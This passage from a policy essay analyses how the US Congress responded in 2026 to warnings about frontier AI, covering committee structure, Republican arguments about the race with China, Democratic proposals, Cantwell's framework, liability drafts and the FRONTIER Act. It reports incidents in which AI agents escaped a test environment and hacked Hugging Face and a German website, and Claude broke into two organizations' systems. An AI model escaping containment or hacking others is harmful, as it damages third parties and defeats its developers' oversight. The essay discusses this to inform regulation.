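Senate offices did not have the more advanced tools that Congress was debating. Someone who asks a chatbot to shorten a speech is using a finished product with its safeguards on, and reads each answer before acting on it. In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents worked together with their safeguards reduced, and one of the models involved was unreleased. Experience with the chatbot could easily mislead a senator in either direction. A clumsy answer might make the warnings seem absurd, and even a brilliant answer would not show whether people could control the model.

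Speaker Johnson, who decided which AI bills reached the House floor, said that he had never used a chatbot. Members can regulate AI without having used it, just as they regulate nuclear plants without having run one, but they need advisers who understand the subject and whom they trust, and Congress had too few of them.

Congress could seek such advice from the Congressional Research Service, its own think tank. In March the service's parent body, the Library of Congress, asked for an extra $5.4 million to build an AI platform that would, among other things, help analyze legislative data for the service. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026) reported that the acting librarian, Robert Newlen, told a House subcommittee that without such a platform "we will be left behind, as will Congress". The money would have helped researchers work with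 AI, but it would not have given Congress the means to test a frontier model.

Congress was also about to lose some of its expertise in technology policy. Amy Klobuchar, Marsha Blackburn and Dick Durbin, who had all worked on it for years, were among the senators retiring or seeking other office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate’s Tech Policy Heavyweights Eye Exit, Signaling New Era* (2026).

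### Many committees, or one

Schumer's three subjects show why no single committee in Congress is the obvious one to handle AI. In the Senate, the Commerce Committee oversees the government's technical standards agency and would expect to handle the testing of models. The Banking Committee handles export controls on chips. The Homeland Security Committee deals with defending water systems and power grids against hackers, and the Intelligence Committee has an interest in all three subjects. A single bill covering them could therefore need the cooperation of several committee chairs, each of whom would have reason to resist losing control of a prominent issue.

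The Senate had already tried to work through its existing committees. In May 2024 Schumer and the same three colleagues published a road map for AI legislation, after almost a year of meetings with companies and others. He then called the committee chairs together and urged them to send AI bills to the floor, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs*. Congress did not pass a general law on frontier AI, although senators had by then sat through three briefings and nine forums, which suggests that they needed more than information.

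In September 2026, Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan *select committee* on AI. A chamber of Congress creates such a committee for a particular subject, usually for a limited time. Solender reported that Ted Lieu had privately pitched the same idea to House Democratic leaders. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, later called for a select committee too.

The argument for a select committee is that a small group of members and staff could study AI full time, and the rest of Congress could draw on what they learned. The anonymous ranking member who thought Coxon was wrong supported the idea for this reason. The lawmaker told Solender that it "would be a waste" to have committee staff learn about AI in depth when a select committee could "do that work for me". This is reasonable, but members who leave all the learning to a select committee would still have to vote on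 its advice, and would struggle to judge whether it was good.

Some members privately objected that a select committee might clash with existing committees over jurisdiction. How serious this is depends on whether the new committee could send bills to the floor, which the early proposals didn't specify. The House Intelligence Committee, formally a select committee, writes legislation, while the select committee on China that the House set up in 2023 could only investigate and recommend. An AI committee modeled on the China committee would take little power from the existing chairs, but its proposals would go to those chairs and could stall there. A committee with power over legislation could move a bill faster, and would therefore meet much more resistance.

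The better argument for even the weaker kind of select committee is that it could investigate. If its chamber had given it subpoena power, it could have demanded OpenAI's records of the German website and made Coxon, Hubinger and OpenAI's security staff testify under oath. Congress could do neither through the September briefings.

Most of Solender's sources thought the idea had wide support and a decent chance of succeeding. But creating a select committee requires a House vote, and Republican leaders showed no sign of wanting such a committee. Lieu's plan therefore depended on Democrats winning the House, and Hakeem Jeffries had not decided whether to pursue it if they did.

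House members who did not want to wait formed a caucus, which needs no vote. On November 19, a group of 26, including seven Republicans, announced an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus led by the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. According to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026), they planned to have AI developers, independent experts and government officials brief lawmakers. A caucus is a voluntary group that cannot send bills to the floor or subpoena companies, so its members would still depend on what their guests chose to tell them.

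## Deciding whether to act: Republican leaders and the race with China

Republicans held the majority in both chambers, so they would decide whether Congress acted on the warnings. President Trump called the alarm a "hoax", but neither Speaker Johnson nor Senate leader John Thune ruled out a law. Johnson was cautious about passing one mainly because, he argued, the United States would lose its lead over China if it slowed its AI companies down.

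### Where Republicans stood

Johnson's emphasis changed from one appearance to the next. On Sunday, September 13, he told CNN that Congress should not impose an emergency moratorium "because China will overlap us" (*Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*, 2026). The same day he told NBC that "we have to put up some guardrails" and that he would call the House back for a vote "if we had a solution" (Phifer, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, 2026). On Monday he said "we may need to do something". On Tuesday he said that AI companies "can self-regulate", but also that "you need independent auditors" and transparency from developers (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026).

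Johnson's statements are more consistent than they look. He opposed both halting AI development and rushing to write rules. He favored audits and openness, with the companies taking the lead. He left open whether a law should require the audits, which matters because a company can call off a voluntary audit or keep the results to itself.

Johnson gave two other reasons for holding back. He said the companies "all have very different ideas on what the guardrails should be", as Phifer quoted him. This is a weak reason, since companies rarely agree on how the government should regulate them, and settling such disagreements is a large part of what legislatures do. He also cited the speed of the technology. A House task force and a Senate working group both published AI principles in 2024, and Johnson said on September 29 that much of that work was already obsolete (*Speaker Johnson Addresses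 Press Following Meeting with President Trump*, 2026). Such rapid change is a good reason not to write detailed test procedures into a statute.

Thune was more willing to legislate. "Congress has a job to do," he said on September 14, his first day back (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). He wanted a "light touch", but said of the most advanced models that "guardrails there make sense to me". Thune, a former chair of the Commerce Committee, had worked on AI legislation for years and was negotiating a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar that would make frontier developers guard against catastrophic risks. On September 23 he went further and said "I do think that the threats are real", though he also complained of fear mongering (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*).

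Some Democrats wanted the Commerce Department to write AI rules, but Thune feared that this would give the executive branch too much power. Yet letting an agency update the rules is the usual way to keep a law from going out of date, which was the problem Johnson described. Each objection is reasonable, but a Congress that accepted both would have found it hard to write detailed rules that lasted.

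Other Republicans ranged more widely. Unless otherwise noted, their positions come from Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), published on September 15:

- **Ted Cruz** was working with Thune on the bill about catastrophic risks. He said his Commerce Committee was "working hard" on a possible markup, but that the question was whether the two parties could agree.
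- **Thom Tillis** of North Carolina, who was retiring from the Senate, rejected Trump's word "hoax". He wanted the industry to work out how to regulate itself first, after which Congress "could codify some of" the results.
- **Josh Hawley** wanted the government to test advanced AI under a program set out in law. He was glad that the administration was doing some testing informally, and wanted to "firm it up".
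- **Nathaniel Moran**, the Texas Republican behind the House bill for an AI off switch, supported a binding requirement on developers.
- **Jay Obernolte** of California was the lead Republican on the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most powerful models. He told Kight and colleagues that he did not know whether more weeks in session would produce a law.
- **Anna Paulina Luna** of Florida wanted the opposite of what Johnson wanted on timing, a special session devoted to AI, according to eNCA.

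None of these proposals was a moratorium. Johnson was answering a demand that came mainly from outside his party, while several Republicans were asking for something much smaller, though they were not pressing very hard. Several senators told Roll Call that their party's policy lunch on September 15 had not covered AI regulation in any depth. The next day, as House members left to campaign, the Democrats Lori Trahan and Don Beyer led an appeal to House leaders, which Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) described as bipartisan. By September 29 the Senate talks had stalled too, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

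### The argument about China

Well before Coxon resigned, Republicans were arguing that the United States had to stay ahead of China in AI. At a Senate hearing on June 11, Jim Banks of Indiana said that the country leading in AI would "set the terms of the world's economy" and have the military advantage. Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, said the United States could not afford to let China gain a technological edge. Quaggin (2026) observed in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* that members of both parties wanted to keep the lead.

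Wanting to keep the lead does not by itself tell anyone how to vote on a safety bill. To get from one to the other, an opponent of regulation needs three steps:

1. Regulation would slow American developers down.
2. If they slowed down, China would catch up or pull ahead.
3. That would be worse than whatever danger the regulation prevented.

The argument fails if any step fails. The first step depends on the rule, the second on the size of the lead, and the third on how seriously one takes the warnings.

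### Which rules would slow developers down

A moratorium obviously would. If American companies stop training new models for six months, they lose six months of training.

At the other extreme, a reporting requirement would slow a company very little. If a law had required OpenAI to tell the government promptly that its AI agents had hacked into a German website, some of the company's lawyers and engineers would have spent time on the report, but it could have kept training models.

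Testing falls in between, and how much it slows a developer depends on the details. Suppose government testers may examine each finished model for six weeks before the public can use it. Every release then comes six weeks later, but the delay does not grow, because the developer can work on the next model in the meantime. If the developer also may not use the model internally during those six weeks, and needs each model to help build the next one, the delays add up. After four models, the company would be 24 weeks behind. As AI systems take over more AI research, the second kind of rule slows developers more. It may also become more necessary, because an unreleased model can do harm too, as one of the models in the Hugging Face attack did.

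House Speaker Mike Johnson's statements support treating an audit requirement differently from a moratorium. He could hardly have called for independent auditors if he thought that any outside check would hand the race to China, and in his remarks of September 29 he said that safety and innovation "are not mutually exclusive pursuits". Yet he had warned on CNN that an emergency session to regulate AI would lose the race, and that warning could apply to an audit requirement as easily as to a moratorium. It is much easier to defend the claim that a moratorium would lose the race than the claim that any regulation would.

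A better argument against even modest rules than the one about audits is that legal duties tend to be more burdensome than lawmakers expect. If a company faces a large penalty for failing to prevent a "catastrophic risk" that the law defines vaguely, its lawyers may hold back safe models. Agencies can also add requirements year after year. Lawmakers can reduce these burdens with clear definitions and narrow powers, but they cannot remove them entirely.

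Johnson supports self-regulation. "If they want to slow it down, they should," he said of the companies, according to Reuters. But a six-month slowdown would reduce the United States' lead by the same amount whether it was voluntary or compulsory, so competition with China alone cannot justify accepting a voluntary slowdown and rejecting a compulsory one.

The best defense of Johnson's position is that if a Chinese rival started to gain, an American developer that had paused voluntarily could resume work the next day, while Congress might take months to repeal a law. Lawmakers could partly address this delay by giving the law an expiry date or letting the president suspend it. But self-regulation would not solve the problem that employees had raised in their July letter, that no company wanted to slow down alone.

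### How large the American lead was

The size of the American lead over China depended on whether one compared AI models or the computing power behind them. In models, the lead was small and shrinking. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%. The newspaper has an obvious interest in reporting a small gap, but its figure fits the trend.

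A percentage on a performance ranking is hard to convert into time, which is what matters in a race. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* cites a Mozilla report that estimated that Chinese *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the American frontier. The report also found them far cheaper to use.

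The best known of these was Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released on July 16. Moonshot claimed it performed about as well as the best available American models. Chris McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), called it probably the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight model from any country. But when the British and American governments tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks, it scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

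That result should count for more in this debate than the overall rankings, because OpenAI's agents had used hacking against Hugging Face and hacking is central to the disaster that Amodei feared. In the summer of 2026, the models most capable of that kind of harm were made by American companies, which were subject to American law. The American lead may be brief, and an open-weight model that caught up would be much harder to control, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

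The American lead in computing power was enormous. In November the research group Epoch AI published an estimate for one of China's largest AI data centers, which the Chinese chipmaker Huawei runs at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes the method. Researchers counted and measured the cooling units visible in satellite images to work out how much electricity the computers inside could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips filled the buildings.

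Epoch's researchers estimated that Horinger had the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, a 2022 Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit. That was roughly 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. The estimate is rough, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. It also doesn't compare the two countries' total capacity. Of the other Chinese data centers the researchers found, though, only two were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Even at the top of the range the gap is very large, and Epoch expected Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

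China also trails in chip production. Somala and Bye (2026) estimated in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's output, and that its main new chip had about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. Together, these estimates put the total computing power of Huawei's output at roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. They expected Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030, largely because US export controls kept it from getting the machines that make the most advanced chips. Memory also limits Huawei's production. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-speed memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

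China lacked good chips to put in its data centers, but it was much closer to the United States in data center capacity and power. It had over 24 gigawatts of data center capacity of all kinds, against 56 in the United States, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). Yew and Wen (2026) reported in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* that China was also adding electricity supply fast enough to help it narrow the AI gap.

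China built models nearly as good as American ones despite its shortage of chips. Bloomberg Intelligence's explanation was that Chinese companies use their hardware more efficiently. Followers also have an easier job than leaders, since they can see which approaches worked. Chips might matter more if AI agents do most AI research, because the number of agents a company can run depends on how many chips it has. The American lead in models could then grow again, even with some time set aside for testing. This was uncertain in 2026, and the lead had shrunk over the previous year.

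### What this means for a moratorium and for testing

These figures support Johnson's case against a long moratorium. If the American lead was about four months and Chinese companies kept working at full speed, a six-month American halt could have let them draw level or pull ahead. A country that loses its lead may struggle to regain it if AI is improving itself. But it is unclear how much Chinese developers were learning from American ones. If they relied heavily on copying, they would have slowed down once there was nothing new to copy, and might have caught up without overtaking.

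The figures are a much weaker reason to reject tests and reports. A few weeks of testing would have used only part of a four-month lead if work on the next model continued in the meantime, and incident reports would have used almost none of it. The lead had also shrunk while Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI, although regulation might have made it shrink faster.

Other American decisions could have affected the lead far more. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Chinese companies could also rent computing power abroad. They would have access to about a million H100s' worth of foreign cloud computing in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to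 Avdeev (2026), on the Russian trade site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post. Both figures exceed a year of Huawei's production, since 1.5 million Huawei chips with half the power of an H100 equal about 750,000 H100s. A member of Congress who cared above all about staying ahead of China had good reason to look at chip sales and cloud rentals before rejecting a reporting requirement.

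### China's own rules

China already regulated AI more than the United States did at the federal level, although people who cite the race with China often assume that only the United States would be slowing itself down. Since August 2023, China has required companies to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities if they offer generative AI services that can influence public opinion. Chinese companies narrowed the gap with their American rivals while these rules were in force, so checks before release do not necessarily prevent a country from competing.

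The comparison is limited because the Chinese rules mostly control what the public sees, including political content, and do not cover research that a company keeps private. The cost of testing for forbidden political speech is a poor guide to the cost of testing for loss of control. Chinese officials can also quickly relax a rule that gets in the way of a national goal, while an American company would have to wait for Congress, an agency or a court.

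Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described both countries as voicing concern about AI while racing to build more powerful models. Each could point to the other as its reason for continuing. An agreement between them would remove much of that reason, because neither would gain from the other's restraint. Johnson rejected an international agency to regulate AI, but he said Trump and Xi Jinping should "keep tabs and make commitments to one another" at their September meeting, as Reuters reported. Such commitments would be hard to arrange, since each side would need some way to check what the other was doing in its data centers. But his proposal suggests that he thought governments could do something about the race.

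### Losing the race or losing control

The third step is to weigh the danger of losing the race against the danger of losing control of AI. Banks said that losing the race would give China more influence over the world economy and a military advantage over the United States. Those are serious harms whether or not AI could go rogue, and someone who thinks loss of control is very unlikely could reasonably put them first. Johnson thought the warnings were overstated, so his conclusion follows from his premises.

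The same conclusion is harder to reach for someone who accepts, as Thune did, that the threats are real. If people lost control of a powerful AI system, the country that built it would gain little from having built it first. The comparison also leaves out precautions that serve both safety and the lead. A developer that cannot contain its AI agents during a test may also struggle to keep spies out, and a stolen American model would help China more than a few weeks of American delay would. Requiring better security could therefore protect the lead.

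Those who put China first reply that the United States cannot make the world safe by restraining only its own companies. If Chinese developers release dangerous models that anyone can download, Americans will need the best available AI to defend themselves, much as Hugging Face used its own agents to catch OpenAI's. On this view, falling behind is itself a safety risk. This is a strong argument against a long halt by one country, but it gives little reason not to tell the government about a break-in.

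The United States could also lose its lead because of an accident. The attack on Hugging Face had already set OpenAI back, without any new law, because the company shut down a research model afterwards. After a disaster on the scale that Amodei feared, voters would probably have demanded an immediate halt, and Johnson would have found it much harder to resist the emergency moratorium he was warning against.

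## Deciding how far to go: Democrats between a pause and narrower rules

Most Democrats who spoke about AI in September already agreed that Congress should act, the question that held Republicans up. "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency," said Johnny Olszewski of Maryland. According to Solender, dozens of members, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action within three days of Coxon's resignation. But they wanted different things. A member who wants to outlaw superintelligence and one who wants companies to publish their safety plans can both call the matter urgent and still disagree about what a bill should say.

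### From a ban to a published safety plan

Bernie Sanders, who sits with the Democrats in the Senate, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, went furthest. Sanders announced that they would soon introduce legislation "to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence altogether". The best argument for going that far is that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system safe. Anthropic's alignment lead had conceded that the company did not know how to do this, and tests can show that a model is dangerous without showing how to fix it. But a pause would also do the most harm if the warnings were wrong or if Chinese developers carried on.

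A slowdown would let companies keep training models but limit how fast they moved. Amodei had asked for one, and the heads of several rival companies had backed him. Hakeem Jeffries was the Democrat best placed to make it party policy, since he stood to decide what the House voted on if his party won. Roll Call reported that on September 14 he cited the work of Lori Trahan of Massachusetts as an example of what Democrats were doing about AI. Trahan's bill was mainly about disclosure, so citing her work committed Jeffries to much less than Amodei wanted. Limits on pace are also hard to write into law, because a statute has to specify which activities must slow down.

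Several Democrats preferred rules that would let companies build powerful models but require them to test the models, report accidents or be able to switch the models off. Ted Lieu's off-switch bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Trahan's FRONTIER Act, written with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would make large developers publish safety frameworks covering whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk". She wanted the Commerce Department, not the national security agencies, to be in charge, "out in the open where the public can see it". Mark Warner of Virginia proposed an AI Safety Board. Amy Klobuchar was negotiating with John Thune over a bill that would create a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe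 models* (2026).

Even these Democrats disagreed. In June Trahan and Obernolte had circulated an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. It would have required large developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits, or face civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Other Democrats were asking for a good part of this, yet the co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI, including Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, also put off some Democrats because it would override state laws on AI development for three years. Trahan said on September 15 that the act should "just be the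 start".

The committee's senior Democrat who told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong felt little pressure to act. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face, so a Democrat who doubted that AI would kill everyone by the end of the decade could still vote to make companies report such incidents, but would have had very little reason to vote for a pause.

### What safety groups asked for

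On September 16, the day the House left to campaign, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to Thune, Chuck Schumer and the rest of the Senate. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026) and signed it with Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

The signatories' main request was for the government, "not AI companies", to set mandatory, enforceable safety standards for advanced AI. They also asked for compulsory, independent audits and closer examination of models before companies deployed them, "both internally and externally". They asked Congress to let states go further than federal law.

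The first two requests depend on each other. If a law only requires each developer to write a safety plan and hire an auditor to check that the developer follows it, a company that promises very little will pass easily. Government standards would give the auditor something better to check against. But without auditors, officials would have to take the company's word that it had met those standards, and OpenAI's first account of the July attack had left out most of what mattered.

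The signatories called the risks "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential" but did not ask for a pause. They described their requests as the minimum they would expect from a federal law. This made the letter easier for cautious senators to accept, and it let groups that wanted much more sign alongside groups that mostly work on consumer protection.

### Cantwell's framework

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted much the same. She opposed the "light touch" that Thune had promised. In a Senate floor speech on September 15, she urged colleagues to stop "saying the industry can do what it wants" and to set strong federal standards backed by independent testing.

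Cantwell was open to a national law in principle. In March she said she was "committed" to developing a federal standard, according to AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026). Earlier in the year she had co-sponsored a bill by Indiana Republican Todd Young that would have had the government develop voluntary testing standards, but by October she wanted binding standards.

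She published her framework on October 7. It was a set of six principles without any legislative text, and an aide said it might become more than one bill. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards, would write measurable safety standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) lists the dangers those standards would have to address:

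- cyberattacks that use AI
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of human control
- automated improvement, and agents that escape from secure test environments

The last item almost exactly describes what happened at OpenAI in July. Systems able to improve themselves in ways that might bypass safety controls would face closer review. Open-source models would get their own standards, and NIST would update all the standards as the technology changed.

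Government testers and outside experts would then test models continuously, and a developer could not release a model until an independent audit confirmed that it met the standards. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), Cantwell's aide said that finding out whether a model can help design a nuclear or biological weapon may take national security expertise, while a private tester may be well suited to finding out whether agents deceive their operators or escape from a test. Developers would also have to disclose risks publicly and report safety incidents, including "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in which a model develops itself or other models without human instruction.

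An audit before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased model. The continuous testing in Cantwell's plan might have helped, depending on how early in a model's development it began. In its letter, the coalition was clearer about timing and asked for models to be examined before companies deployed them internally.

Cantwell also left the penalties open. Her aide said they could be civil or criminal, depending on the violation, and would be settled in negotiations. That is understandable in a statement of principles, but a company deciding whether to delay a profitable model will want to know the penalty for not delaying it.

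The framework fit poorly with the bill Thune was negotiating, and Cantwell was not part of those talks. Thune feared giving too much power over AI to the Commerce Department, which includes NIST. The libertarian Cato Institute responded that a federal framework could do good, but only if it replaced the states' rules (Londono, 2026, *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*). Cantwell's views still mattered because she was in line to chair the committee again if Democrats won the Senate.

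### Trahan's liability draft

On the same day, Trahan released a different kind of proposal, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act. It was a *discussion draft*, which a member circulates for comment before introducing a bill. In her press release, carried by Targeted News Service, she presented it as a way to hold developers accountable for harm their agents cause. It would make it easier for third parties to sue, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. A third party here is someone outside the dealings between a developer and its customer, such as a company whose servers another firm's agent breaks into.

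The most important term would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, as Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Lawyers call this *strict liability*. Under the usual alternative, *negligence*, the victim has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable precautions. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) identified the choice between the two as a core dispute.

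In a negligence suit over the July attack, OpenAI could have argued that it ran its test in a closed environment and that its agents escaped through a flaw nobody knew about. Hugging Face would then have needed evidence about OpenAI's precautions, and OpenAI held most of that evidence. Under strict liability, OpenAI's argument would have been irrelevant, and Hugging Face would mainly have had to show that OpenAI's agents did the damage.

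Josh Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy had already proposed a narrower Senate bill. It would create civil and criminal liability for developers that fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). A developer with good safeguards could therefore defend itself under the Hawley–Murphy bill but not under Trahan's draft.

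Liability was also the one part of the Democrats' program that came close to the administration's position. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules, as Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Legal experts doubted that existing law was adequate. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that when an agent does something for which a person could be prosecuted, current law may hold nobody responsible, Stanciuc reported. If Weil is right, anyone who wants lawsuits to keep AI safe has a reason to support a bill similar to Trahan's.

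There are good objections to strict liability. A business that customizes an agent and gives it a reckless task may deserve more of the blame than the developer, and the developer of an open-source model may not even know the business exists. Courts award damages only after the harm, though a developer that expects to pay for every break-in will spend more on preventing them. Liability works much less well for the disaster Amodei described, because a company may be unable to pay for hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it does not work at all for extinction.

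Victims also have to know they were harmed before they can sue. The two organizations that Anthropic reached after Claude broke into their systems had not noticed the break-ins. Without a duty to report incidents, like the one Cantwell proposed, companies in that position might never learn that they had reason to sue.

### A modest bill now or a stronger one in 2027

Many Democrats talked about dealing with AI after the election. Joe Morelle of New York told Solender that it should be "one of our top priorities in the next Congress", and said Republicans should be ashamed of having done nothing. Greg Landsman of Ohio said the federal debt would take decades to fix, whereas AI was "so straightforward", and that everyone wanted regulation, "including the industry".

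Landsman's complaint about Speaker Johnson is a better argument for acting at once than for waiting. It is also too optimistic, because the companies wanted different rules and House Democrats had spent part of the summer rejecting each other's drafts.

The case for waiting is mostly about bargaining power. With a majority, Democrats would choose the committee chairs and decide what reached the floor, so Cantwell would shape the Senate's bill instead of Ted Cruz. A weak law passed in September could also have left the country with fewer protections than before if it overrode state laws for three years, as the FRONTIER Act would. Members might then have considered the subject closed.

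Even with a majority, Democrats would need Republican votes to pass most bills in the Senate, and Trump could veto them until January 2029. Waiting could let Democrats start from a better bill, but they would still have to compromise to get it into law.

How much harm the delay would do depends partly on whether the warnings were right. The new Congress was due to begin less than four months after September 14. Amodei forecast that the danger of a hugely destructive group of agents would come between March and September 2027. If the new Congress took six months to pass a bill, it would finish in July, well into that period, and NIST would then have to write the standards.

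A modest law would probably not have stopped such a disaster either, but it could have produced evidence sooner. A reporting rule in force by the autumn would have brought cases like the hacked German website to the government promptly. Members drafting a stronger bill in January would then have known much more about what it needed to prevent.

If the warnings were wrong, waiting would have done almost no harm, but a reporting rule would have done very little harm either. On the risks alone, a modest bill in September looks better than none, whichever side was right about Coxon. The argument for waiting therefore depends on whether a weak law would have blocked a stronger one. That is plausible for a bill that overrides state laws, but much less plausible for one that only requires companies to report incidents. Holding out for a better bill is also risky, because even a popular bill can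 stall for years, as the Kids Online Safety Act had.

Democrats could not have passed a modest bill alone in September, and IAPP judged that the chance of any AI safety law passing before the election might be remote. They could choose only how hard to bargain and how much to give up. After winning both chambers in November, they were preparing bills on independent testing, consumer safeguards and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), citing Reuters.

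## Rules that make developers disclose, test and report

By the end of September 2026, members of Congress had written at least three bills that would let companies keep building powerful models but require them to disclose much more about those models. The bills differed mainly in who would check the developers. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan wanted licensed private firms to judge developers' safety plans. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wanted the Energy Department to test the models. Mark Warner wanted a government board to set standards that developers would have to meet.

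### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, had been one part of their much longer June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan revised it after the election, so members had the July text in September.

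The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers any company that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Running at full speed, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips would take almost four months to perform that many. A company's obligations depend on its revenue and AI development spending over the previous three years. A *large* developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion. A *very large* developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

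A company has to meet both conditions to reach a tier, so one that spent billions on research and sold nothing would escape most of the rules. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, which reassures small companies but would become a problem if researchers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

Each tier adds duties to the one below:

- Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model by the day of its release, including the results of its risk assessments. It would also report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
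- A large developer would also publish a *frontier AI framework*, a plan for handling catastrophic risks, and would have to follow it. An outside auditor would check every year whether it had.
- A very large developer would also hire an *independent verification organization*, a private firm with a government license. At least every six months, this verifier would report on whether the plan and the company's precautions were good enough.

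A company would have to explain in its framework at what level of ability it would treat a model as a possible catastrophic risk, and how it tests for that. It would also have to explain how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and how it protects the model's *weights*, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

The bill defines *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to do at least one of the following in that incident:

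- give help that is not publicly available to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

Loss of control therefore counts as a catastrophic risk only if it could cause harm on that scale. The attack on Hugging Face did far less harm, but a company would still have to consider whether a more capable group of agents could cause that much.

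The verifier would have to find only that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, not that the model is safe. The Food and Drug Administration uses similar reasoning to approve medicines with dangerous side effects. But a patient who takes a risky medicine may also benefit from it, while an AI disaster could kill people who never used the model. A developer could also pass the test easily by valuing its model's future benefits at trillions of dollars, which would outweigh a small chance of a very expensive disaster, and there is no agreed figure for the cost of extinction.

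A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, receive the incident reports and license the verifiers. The penalty for breaking these rules would be up to $1 million per violation, and each further day would count as another violation. Reporting an incident 30 days late could cost about $30 million, a small amount for a company that has spent $10 billion on AI.

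House Speaker Mike Johnson had complained that Congress's earlier work on AI was already obsolete. Verifiers partly address this problem because they can change their methods without a new law. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King praised the bill for this flexibility and called it the most promising proposal to date for governing the risks of frontier AI. Its sponsors also wanted one national standard, so the bill would override some state laws.

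### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

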